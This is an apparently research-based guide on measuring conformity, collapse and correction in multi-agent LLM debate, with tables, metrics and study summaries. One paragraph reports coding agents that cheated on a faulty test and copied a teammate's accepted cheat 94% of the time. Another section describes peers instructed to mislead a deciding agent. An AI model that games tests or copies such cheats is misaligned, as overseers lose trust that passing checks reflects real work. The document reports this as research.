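### Count how many peers had the right answer

An agent can adopt the right answer from a peer only if at least one peer has it. One experiment tested how much this matters in 250 cases where an agent was initially wrong and had kept its answer in the no-peer control. The agent then saw four invented peer answers. When none of them was right, the agent ended up right 5.6% of the time. One right peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. A single right peer had little effect because the other three all gave the same wrong answer.

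Favourable conditions were uncommon in the real discussions. Of the 1,811 wrong answers that persisted in the no-peer control, 49.2% came from agents with no right peer and 11.3% from agents whose peers were mostly right.

The agents showed some ability to recognise a right answer when one was available. In the answers-only condition, 33.1% of the wrong agents with at least one right peer switched to the right answer, while 24.4% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. With reasoning, the figures were 40.4% and 32.1%. All four figures are adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's initial answer.

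Agents were much more vulnerable when no peer shared their right answer. In 98 such cases, the agent adopted a peer's wrong answer 68.4% of the time after seeing only the answers, and 95.9% of the time after reading the reasoning. A group that starts with one right member therefore has little chance of keeping that member right, and even less of being persuaded by it.

These rates differ greatly between models, so an operator who switches models needs to run the control again. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing peers' answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% after seeing peers' answers, so seeing them may have made it less likely to change its own. Among answers that had stayed the same in the no-peer control, DeepSeek adopted a peer's answer about 22% of the time and Qwen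 about 39%. In both models, adoptions from wrong to right and from right to wrong were almost equally common.

### Sort the group's answers with a transition table

Individual gains may not improve the group's answers, so the operator should also sort those answers. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) do this in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* with a transition table, which compares the majority answer before discussion with the majority answer afterward. In their example, three copies of GLM-4.6 answered 200 MMLU-Pro questions and then discussed them for three rounds.

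| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial majority right | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5% because the discussion turned six right answers wrong (collapses) and five wrong answers right (corrections). The change in accuracy is the number of corrections minus the number of collapses, divided by the number of questions, so accuracy can barely change even when many answers do. On the science questions of GPQA, three copies of Mistral Small 4 had 20 collapses and 21 corrections, and accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

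Collapses should be counted as a share of the majorities that were right before discussion, and corrections as a share of those that were wrong. In GLM-4.6's discussions, 6 of 152 right majorities collapsed (3.9%) and 5 of 48 wrong ones were corrected (10.4%). A stronger model would start with fewer wrong majorities, so even if it corrected the same share of them, it would have fewer corrections to offset its collapses.

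The table also depends on how the software reads answers and breaks ties. Li and colleagues broke ties alphabetically, which decided about 10% of the majorities in the traces they examined. When they applied a stricter rule for extracting answers, they could still classify 957 debates, and 55 of those moved to a different cell. A net difference of one or two questions therefore means very little.

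Counting revisions cannot replace this table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate during discussion, but Llama lost 8.5% of its right majorities, while Sonnet lost 2.2%. The Sonnet figure comes from only 120 debates, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### When groups collapse, and which ones

Across 6,925 MMLU-Pro debates with six models, Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses. They dated each one to the round in which a correct majority first became wrong: round 1 for 149 collapses (58.9%), round 2 for 47 and round 3 for 57. Stopping after one exchange would have come too late to prevent most of them.

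In a wider comparison of 14 models, the average share of correct majorities that collapsed was 0% for DeepSeek, 0.3% for Google, 1.5% for OpenAI, 2.2% for Anthropic, 8.5% for Meta, 10.2% for Phi and 25.1% for Qwen. Most of these families had only one or two models in the comparison, so the figures are better evidence about the tested models than about each company's models in general.

The Qwen figure is also much too high. Four of the six Qwen models ran in a mode that writes long reasoning before answering, apparently with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Most of their responses ended before giving a final answer, so the software looked for an option letter in the unfinished text. These four models had collapse rates of 22% to 48%. When the researchers reran them with that mode turned off, the rates fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%, which would lower the family average to about 4%. Anyone who finds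 a high collapse rate should first check that the agents finished their answers.

Longer reasoning doesn't eliminate collapse, even when it runs to completion. With gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort raised from low to medium and enough room for full answers, initial accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.6%, while collapses fell from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49 on 2,000 questions.

Li and colleagues also ran a no-peer control in 12 combinations of model and question set. Agents that revised alone scored 1.4 to 4.8 points below agents that discussed, starting from the same saved round 0 answers, which seems to contradict the GPT-4o result. However, this scoring counted every tie as wrong, and three agents tied more often when they worked alone. When the researchers gave each tie the average score of a random choice among the tied answers, the differences ranged from 1.6 points in favour of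 discussion to 0.4 points against it. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from getting the agents to settle on one answer, and a tie-breaking rule would have supplied part of it with less computation.

### Why keeping the initial answer can make things worse

Ignoring the discussion and always returning the initial majority answer protects right answers that discussion would ruin, but it can lower accuracy overall. Li and colleagues tested this rule by replaying 6,525 saved debates among copies of four small models. It prevented all 251 collapses but also lost 804 corrections, so the group would have been right on 553 fewer questions, a drop in accuracy of 8.5 points.

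One model, Qwen3-4B, accounted for 461 of the lost corrections and only 50 of the prevented collapses. Excluding that model, the rule would still have lost 343 corrections while preventing 201 collapses. The replay doesn't show how many of those corrections the agents would have made by reconsidering on their own, so it is clearer evidence for letting agents revise their answers than for letting them talk to each other.

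To judge rules of this kind, the researchers use a signed score:

score = (cost of a collapse × collapses prevented) − (cost of losing a correction × corrections lost).

If a collapse and a lost correction each have a weight of 1, the score is the change in the number of right answers. Always keeping the initial answer then scores 251 − 804 = −553. If a collapse counts twice as much as a lost correction, the score is 502 − 804 = −302, and if it counts four times as much, the score is 1,004 − 804 = +200. The score is zero when a collapse counts 804 / 251, or about 3.2, times as much as a lost correction.

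Weighting the two errors unequally needs a justification, because both leave the user with a wrong answer. Suppose a company sends split votes to a human reviewer but acts on unanimous ones immediately. It would act on a collapse that ends in unanimity without review, whereas a wrong initial majority of two to one would go to the reviewer. The company might reasonably give the collapse more weight. It should choose the ratio of the weights before seeing the results, since almost any rule can look good under some ratio.

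More selective rules have not done much better. One rule returned the initial majority answer whenever the majority changed in round 1. On 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, a net gain of 18. But all the collapses in that set came from the four Qwen models with unfinished answers. In the rerun, the same rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections. Another rule used a preliminary test of how easily each model changed its answer under pressure, but it never intervened after the researchers tuned it for the best net result.

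### Groups of stronger and weaker models

The experiments so far mostly used copies of one model. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed three older models of different ability. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. The researchers had groups of three discuss for two rounds, used 100 questions per task and repeated the test five times. The table shows the majority's accuracy before and after discussion.

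| Group | Common sense | MMLU | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
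| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 comparisons, including all seven on common-sense questions. Many of the differences are small relative to the standard errors of one to four points, but the losses of 7 to 12 points on MMLU in three of the groups with a Mistral agent are harder to attribute to chance. Accuracy could fall even when the stronger agents were in the majority, as when two Llama agents did worse on every task after talking with one Mistral agent.

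For mixed groups, the initial vote alone is too lenient a baseline. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU through discussion but still finished 19 points below GPT-4o-mini working alone. An operator should therefore also compare the group with its best member, as the *SLMJury* study of model judges did.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce how often they abandoned right ones. But the study had no control in which agents revised their answers without seeing their peers' answers, so some of the changes may have come from the request to revise.

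Mixed groups can also become more accurate through discussion. Li and colleagues ran three small trials with newer models on 200 MMLU-Pro questions each. A group of Mistral Small 4, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 74.0% to 81.0%, with 19 corrections and 5 collapses. When Qwen3-4B replaced Llama, the group started and finished at 71.5%, with seven corrections and seven collapses. Between 20 and 28 questions in each trial began without a clear leading answer, so the exact gains depend on the rule for handling ties.

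### When no correct answer is known

In ordinary use, the operator can count changed answers but can't tell which changes were improvements. A transition table from earlier test questions can provide a rough guide. Suppose a discussion has overturned the initial majority. In the GLM-4.6 test, the final majority was right in five such cases and the initial majority in six, which gives little reason to prefer either. In the replay of four small models, the final majority was right in 804 cases and the initial one in 251, which favours the final answer by more than three to one. For the Llama model in that replay, the split was much closer, at 98 to 86. In some other cases, the group will have moved from one wrong answer to another, so both majorities will be wrong.

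The test set must be large enough to estimate these rates precisely. With 6 collapses among 152 right majorities, the 95% interval for the collapse rate is about 2% to 8%. With 5 corrections among 48 wrong majorities, the interval for the correction rate is about 5% to 22%. Two hundred questions can be enough to show that a system is dangerous, but not to tell two similar systems apart. The questions also need to resemble those the agents will discuss in practice, since a model that discusses exam questions well may discuss contracts badly.

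Disagreement at round 0 is a useful warning sign, and measuring it requires no answer key. Across nine 200-question runs, Li and colleagues examined the 1,365 debates that began with a correct majority. When a debate that collapsed is paired at random with one that did not, the collapsed debate had more initial disagreement about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. But initial disagreement also precedes corrections, so it identifies questions where discussion could change the outcome without predicting whether the change will be for better or worse.

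*Not All Flips Are Conformity* encountered the same limit when it tried to prevent harmful changes. The researchers predicted each agent's behaviour from nine features available at round 0, such as the agent's confidence and the number of peers on its side. The predictions identified fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but much less well which would give up a right answer for a wrong one. The researchers then told the fifth of agents predicted to be most likely to switch that they should change their answer only if they could find a concrete reason. Those agents made fewer harmful changes but also fewer helpful ones, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were right and at high risk of switching.

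An initial confidence score may help decide which questions to discuss. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), one model classified how arguments relate to each other, others debated its prediction, and a judge decided. Debating every case changed 249 predictions for the better and 236 for the worse. Debate clearly helped when the first model's confidence margin was below 0.6, but above 0.8, 62% of the changes were for the worse. The researchers therefore limited debate to the least certain 14% of cases. Such signals may not work as well elsewhere. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to choose questions for debate from the results of a three-way vote, which identified where debate was safe but not where it was useful.

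Independent checks are more reliable where they exist. A program can rerun a calculation, test code or look up a quoted passage, and the operator can then accept a changed answer only if it passes. For questions with no correct answer, such as which of two reasonable policies to prefer, a change can't be classed as a collapse or a correction. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) studies such questions and rates the disagreement within the debate. The operator can also report how often the group's choice changed and how often it would have changed without peers.

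For a single important question, the operator can run the no-peer control alongside the discussion and compare the agents' majority answer at the start, after they reconsider alone, and after they discuss. If the answer differs only after discussion, the peers' messages may be responsible, and a person should read the argument that preceded the change before accepting the new answer. If all three answers agree, the discussion did not change the outcome, but the agents may still be wrong because they share a misconception.

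## How to test what makes one agent follow another

The no-peer control estimates how many changes the peers caused, but it can't show which part of a peer's message caused them. An agent may switch because of the argument, the bare answer, the number of peers who gave it or the name attached to it. To separate these, an operator can replay a saved discussion up to the point where an agent is about to respond, change one thing in the prompt, and compare the agent's new answer with its answer to the original prompt. The question, the agent's own earlier response and the model's settings stay the same. Because answers are partly random, the comparison needs many questions or many repetitions.

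### Measuring the pull of a message

A count of changed answers misses smaller effects. If a message raises an agent's chance of adopting a peer's answer from 5% to 45%, the agent will still keep its old answer more than half the time. With some models, the operator can detect such shifts by reading the probability of each possible next word. The operator ends the prompt with the start of a final-answer line, so that the model has to continue with an option letter, and records the probability of each letter.

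If the receiving agent previously answered X and its peer answered Y, the margin between the two answers is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

The margin m is the natural logarithm of the odds p(Y)/p(X), measured in logits. It is negative when the receiver favours its own answer, X, and positive when it favours the peer's answer, Y. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. If the receiver gives X a probability of 80% and Y 20%, the odds of Y are 0.25, and an increase of one logit raises them to 0.68, or a probability of about 40%. If Y had started at 1%, the same shift would have raised it only to 2.7%. An equally strong message can therefore change one agent's answer but not a more confident agent's.

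Many commercial models don't report these probabilities, but an operator can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six leading commercial models each question 100 times without other participants and 100 times with invented answers from other participants. They compared how often the models chose the participants' answer in each condition. With 100 trials per condition, chance can produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points when a model chooses that answer about half the time, so detecting smaller effects takes more trials.

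Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used the margin to study what drives peer influence. They assembled 2,400 questions, a third each on knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety (for example, whether to refuse a harmful request). Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700 do not, so a changed answer to one of them, such as whether legislators should face term limits, is evidence of influence but not of improvement. Three copies of one model discussed each question for three rounds, with a no-peer control of the same length. The researchers repeated this with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, but researchers can inspect and alter their internal workings.

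### Answers fixed before the reasoning

When an agent changes its answer, it usually writes some reasoning first and states the new answer at the end. Batra and colleagues collected such responses, cut the reasoning off at various points and made the agent answer from each point. At the earliest cut, the agent had read its peers' messages but had not yet written any of its response.

On Qwen, the forced answer at that point already matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65.4% of the changes made during discussion, compared with 22.3% in the no-peer control. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma. Among agents that went on to keep their old answer, the early forced answer matched it at least 97% of the time, so the procedure doesn't itself push agents towards their peers.

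Two further tests on Qwen replaced the agent's reasoning with other text before forcing the answer. When the replacement was a neutral sentence repeated to the same length, the gap between discussion and control stayed large, at 47 points. The gap shrank to under 5 points when the replacement was reasoning the model had written about a different question, mostly because the match rate in the control rose to 48.0%. The rate in discussion fell only to 52.6%. This result is hard to interpret because it is unclear why irrelevant reasoning should make an agent's later answer easier to predict.

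In many of these changes, then, the agent had already switched before it wrote anything like "I rechecked the calculation and now agree". The switch could still be a good one, because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word and may have recognised a sound argument while doing so. A third to a half of the changes were not yet visible at the earliest cut, so the agent's own reasoning may have mattered in those cases.

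### The answer and the argument

To separate the effect of a peer's answer from the effect of its reasoning, the researchers prepared four versions of the first-round prompt: one with the peers' full responses, one with only their final-answer lines, one with the responses without those lines, and one with no peers. They measured how far each of the first three moved the margin from its no-peer value.

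On Qwen, the answers alone raised the log-odds of the peer's answer by 0.59 logits, multiplying the odds by 1.8. The reasoning alone raised them by 1.31 logits, multiplying the odds by 3.7. The full responses raised them by 1.95 logits, close to the sum of the two separate effects. Reasoning accounted for 69% of that sum on Qwen and 60% on Gemma, where the full responses had a much larger effect of 5.23 logits. The sum was less close to the full effect on Llama, where it was 0.69 logits too low, and on Gemma, where it was 0.43 logits too high.

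The share credited to reasoning is probably too high, because deleting the last line of a response leaves the answer in place if the reasoning has already stated it, as worked solutions usually do. In the GPT-4o experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the peers' bare answers accounted for most of the additional changes, and their reasoning added less than four points. Both results may be right, since that experiment counted the answers agents gave after responding in full, while the margins here come from forced answers.

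A cleaner way to test the argument is to keep the answer fixed and vary how persuasive the argument is. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) had three named peers argue for the same wrong answer to questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer confidently by itself. Llama gave up its right answer on 75.75% of the questions when the arguments were persuasive, and on 30.25% when they were deliberately weak. When the persuasive arguments appeared as three anonymous perspectives, the rate was 35.75%, but adding one line stating that all three agreed raised it to 81%. An operator whose software inserts such a summary between rounds should test the discussion without it.

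Batra and colleagues also studied how peer messages reach the answer inside the model. Most language models carry information from earlier words to later ones through a mechanism called attention, so the researchers blocked attention to the peers' messages at every later position. This removed the whole effect on Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it on Qwen, which also carries context through layers that don't use ordinary attention. Blocking attention would therefore underestimate peer influence in models built like Qwen.

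### Who the message seems to come from

A typical prompt labels one response as the agent's own and the others as peers'. Batra and colleagues swapped the text under these labels without changing its wording. They also varied where the text appeared and, in a separate experiment, added a description of the peer. The table shows how far, in logits, each change moved the margin towards the relevant text or peer.

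| Change to the prompt | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text labelled as the receiver's own instead of a peer's | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Same text moved to a different position | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Peer described as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Peer described as having a strong track record instead of a poor one | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |

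The "own" label multiplied the odds of an answer by 2.1 to 3.7. Kumarappan and Mujoo found something similar when they presented the persuasive arguments as the model's own earlier turns. Llama then gave up 97.75% of its right answers, up from 75.75%. But the figure was just as high when the same arguments appeared as the output of a software tool, so ownership may not explain this increase.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They gave each agent one peer and looked at cases where the two disagreed. If identical agents ignored the labels, they should on average move to the peer's answer as often as they keep their own. On professional medicine questions, Qwen2.5-32B moved to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%. With the labels removed, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Labels shifted agents towards their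 peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

All three studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. One possible reason is that the two studies that found a preference for the "own" label forced an immediate answer, whereas Choi and colleagues let agents write a full response first. Removing labels also changes the prompt's wording, which can itself affect the results. Until someone tests these explanations, an operator can't assume which way labels will bias agents and should compare labelled and unlabelled versions of the actual prompt. The comparison may be worthwhile because, for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing labels cut the rate at which right agents switched to a wrong peer's answer by 64.3%, while wrong agents became only 14.9% less likely to correct themselves when the peer was right.

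The descriptions in the lower half of the table had a more consistent effect. Track record mattered more than status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. The comparison somewhat favours track record, because it sets a good record against a bad one but a professor against an unremarkable member of the public. Following a peer with a good record on similar questions is sensible if the record is real, but in these experiments the record was an invented phrase in the prompt that the agents could not check.

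Group labels can change how often a model follows its peers, even when the labels carry no information about reliability. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Some of the groups were meaningful, such as AI systems and humans, but the largest drop, to 4.2%, came with groups called "Blue" and "Green" that had no stated purpose. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate without labels halved to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups became too small to distinguish from chance.

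### How many peers, and how they argue

More peers usually have more influence, up to a point. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, 23 open models abandoned 11.2% of their correct MMLU answers for the answer of one wrong peer, and 22.8% when four peers gave the same wrong answer. Adding a one-line reason raised this slightly, to 24.9%. Having the peers express great certainty lowered it to 18.6%.

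Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found a similar pattern in newer commercial models, including GPT-6-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models filled in a missing word in a sentence, and the invented participants all preferred a word other than the model's usual choice. When the model itself often produced that word, one participant raised its use by 22 points and ten raised it by 49, with most of the increase coming from the first five. When the word's meaning was very different from that of the model's usual choice, even ten participants had essentially no effect. Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so these shifts are better evidence of influence than of error. They also suggest that peers influence a model most when they propose an answer it could plausibly have given on its own.

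In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a single agent that reads five peers' opinions and makes the final decision. They instructed between zero and five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most deciding models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy dropped sharply with three. Part of the drop may be due to obedience to the prompt, which told the deciding agent to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses.

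Longer arguments were also more misleading. When a single misleading peer extended its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about ten points on questions whose text contained the facts needed to answer them. Rhetorical style had less consistent effects. Qwen2.5-14B became less accurate on MMLU-Pro when three misleading peers were told to stress their credibility or their logic, and emotional appeals also misled it on some ambiguous questions, but none of the styles gave the peers more influence over the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Because these peers were instructed to mislead, the results are better evidence about deliberate manipulation than about honest mistakes.

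The studies disagree about whether one dissenter protects the receiver. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, the share of right answers the model gave up fell by 54 to 73 points when one peer argued for the right answer. In the test of 23 open models, one correct dissenter reduced that share from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU. Soffer and colleagues found no benefit when the dissenter came from the same group as the majority. When the majority belonged to the receiver's own group, a dissenter from outside raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer to 21.4%. An operator who adds a dissenting agent as a safeguard therefore needs to test it with the group's actual models and prompts.

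In an experiment that uses only wrong peers, an agent that never listens to anyone would get a perfect score. The test of 23 models therefore also showed each model a unanimous right answer to questions it had got wrong. Every instruction that clearly helped models resist wrong peers also made them less willing to accept right ones. On MMLU, the most effective instruction from earlier research raised the rate at which models kept their right answers by 7.9 points, but lowered the rate at which they accepted corrections by 15.3 points. Asking models to work through the question before answering improved both rates on the MMLU subjects where they could usually derive the answer, but not on harder science questions or factual recall.

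Agents can also copy one another's behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents copied the same cheat less often when it was labelled as rejected, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it.

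### What following does to the group

Batra and colleagues also measured how this influence affects the group's answer. They used only questions that had a reference answer, a fixed list of options, and a readable answer from every agent. Unreadable answers were most common in round 0, and counting them as wrong would have inflated the gain from discussion to about three points. For Gemma, the paper gives only the differences.

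| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the initial vote | 88.0% | 77.3% | – |
| Accuracy after three rounds of discussion | 89.2% | 77.8% | – |
| Difference in points | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous errors in the no-peer control | 6.6% | 11.8% | – |
| Unanimous errors after discussion | 9.8% | 19.2% | – |
| Difference in points | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Llama's accuracy gain over the initial vote may be zero. Only Llama clearly benefited from discussion when compared with the no-peer control, because its agents became less accurate when they revised alone. Unanimous errors increased in all three models.

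This matters to anyone who uses disagreement to decide which answers to check. After discussion, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of the questions, and all three agents gave the same wrong answer on 9.8%. Disagreement would therefore have flagged only about one in eleven of Qwen's errors, and about one in seven of Llama's.

The agents mostly reached unanimity by joining the existing majority. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer in 76% of cases on Qwen, 73% on Llama and 83% on Gemma. When the initial majority was wrong, all three agents ended the discussion on that answer 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama. When the agents had no contact, all three ended on it 54% of the time on Qwen and 43% on Llama.

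### Counting effective independent voters

The number of effective independent voters puts a figure on this loss of independence. Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's score, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' scores. The variance of the sum of three scores is 3σ² plus 2ρσ² for each of the three pairs, or 3σ² + 6ρσ². The average score is a third of the sum, so its variance is a ninth as large:

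σ²(1 + 2ρ) / 3.

The average of n independent voters has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

The group is equivalent to three independent voters if ρ = 0, 1.5 if ρ = 0.5, and one if ρ = 1, where the agents are always right or wrong together. A negative correlation gives more than three, because the agents tend to make mistakes on different questions. The formula describes how well errors average out, but doesn't predict the exact accuracy of a majority vote.

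Batra and colleagues ran twelve-round discussions on 600 of the questions. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, the groups were equivalent to 1.51 to 1.87 independent voters after the first round and 1.02 to 1.07 after the twelfth. Groups whose agents had no contact were still equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 at the end. These final values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.90 to 0.97 with discussion and 0.21 to 0.38 without.

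Choosing questions on which the agents disagreed makes the loss of independence look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Copies of one model have little independence even without contact. Across all questions with a reference answer, each model's group was worth only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters without contact, and 1.07 after three rounds of discussion.

Good corrections also make agents' scores more correlated. Suppose three independent agents are each right 60% of the time. They count as three effective voters, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If an agent with the right answer can often convince the others, all three might be right on 80% of the questions after discussion and all wrong on the rest. The group would then count as only one effective voter, but its answer would be right 80% of the time instead of 64.8%. A low number of effective voters therefore means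 that the agents' final agreement adds little to any one agent's final answer, not that discussion made the answer worse.

Accuracy can distinguish the two possibilities. If good corrections had produced most of the added correlation in these experiments, the groups should have become clearly more accurate than the initial vote. Their accuracy rose by about one point at most, while unanimous errors were several points more common than in the no-peer control. Accuracy did improve on some types of question, however. Llama's rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. These results come from small models in groups of identical copies, and groups of stronger or more varied models might produce more good corrections.

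### Telling agents how they relate to one another

An operator can raise or lower agreement among agents just by describing their relationships. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of three different models in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their instructions specified how favourably the agents regarded one another, how much they trusted one another's statements, or how they responded to one another's proposals. They made each relationship positive or negative and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

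A group of open models answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions under instructions that made them either resistant or receptive to one another's proposals. When they were receptive instead of resistant, the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus rose from 33.8% to 76.9%. The share ending in consensus on a wrong answer rose from 11.2% to 32.0%, and the share ending in consensus on the right answer rose from about 23% to 45%, so the extra agreement was partly copying of errors and partly correction. The probability that a consensus was right fell from 66.9% to 58.4%.

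Comparing friendly agents only with hostile ones can make friendly instructions look better than they are. In the open-model groups, accuracy was higher with positive relationships than with negative ones in all six comparisons on questions with right answers. But relative to groups with no relationship instructions, positive relationships lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons across the open and GPT groups. Telling agents that their relationships were neutral lowered both accuracy and consensus in all 12. The baseline should therefore be the original prompt, which doesn't mention relationships, rather than one that calls them neutral.

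## How to measure influence and convergence in a transcript

An operator who can't rerun the agents, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn the model, has only the transcript. It shows who spoke when, who changed an answer, how quickly the group agreed and whose answer won. Influence can produce all of these patterns, but so can other causes.

### Who speaks first and whose answer wins

When agents speak in turn, only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else. Suppose the second speaker would have chosen B on its own but writes A after reading the first speaker's case for A. The two agents then appear to have agreed from the start, and a count of changed answers misses the first speaker's influence.

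Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, avoided this problem by also asking each model every question on its own. Their groups had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, in ten pairings from seven models. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers became the group's answer. The stronger agent spoke either before or after both weaker ones, and they tested both orders on the same 798 multiple-choice questions.

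The researchers then took the questions on which the strong and weak models gave different standalone answers and the group's final answer matched one of the two. These questions made up about 45% of the total. The researchers measured the strong model's influence by the share of them on which the group's final answer matched the strong model's.

| | Strong agent speaks last | Strong agent speaks first |
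|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's answer prevails | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Group accuracy | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The 79.8% may overstate influence, because the weak agents might have moved to the strong model's answer by reconsidering alone. The 21-point difference between the two orders is better evidence of influence, since the models and questions were the same in both. Accuracy depended much less on the order, and both orders beat the strong model working alone, which scored 62.3%.

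Words and turns are also easy to count in a transcript, but the counts are poor measures of influence. Agents that Xu and colleagues instructed to be outgoing generally wrote longer messages than agents instructed to be reserved, yet the strong agent's answer prevailed slightly less often under either instruction than under neither. Making the strong agent less agreeable, which had no systematic effect on message length, raised that rate by 9.6 points when it spoke last and improved accuracy by 1.6 points. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well raised the rate further, from 68.4% to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. Because the weak agents were sometimes right, a group can lose accuracy by deferring too much to its strongest member.

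### How quickly the group agrees

Fast agreement can mean that the question was easy or that the agents copied one another. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles to study agreement. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Agents first assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time. Each agent could revise its answer for a character before moving on to the next.

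The researchers varied the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents saw one another's confidence, the order in which they discussed the characters, the number of passes and the size of the puzzle. They then estimated how each factor related to the results while holding the others constant. Groups that started without a clear majority agreed less during the discussion, but the share of roles they got right in their final answers was about 8.5 percentage points higher. The order in which agents discussed the characters had no clear effect. This doesn't conflict with the first-speaker result, which concerns the order in which agents speak. Larger groups did better, but the researchers had enlarged them by adding the strongest model, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability.

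Discussion raised the share of puzzles that the group solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3% for four-character puzzles and from 3.3% to 36.0% for eight-character puzzles. Working through the characters one by one might explain much of the gain, but the study has no control in which agents did this without peers.

The same gap affects the study's measure of majority pressure. When it started in a majority that was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as little as 3.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker agents defer to the group, but an agent that can't solve the puzzle would also stay wrong without any peers.

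### Estimating influence weights

Opinion-dynamics models try to extract more from a transcript by assigning a number to each agent's influence on each other agent. They need opinions in numerical form, such as the probability an agent gives to answer D. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the group's current opinions, its own included:

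next opinion of agent i = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

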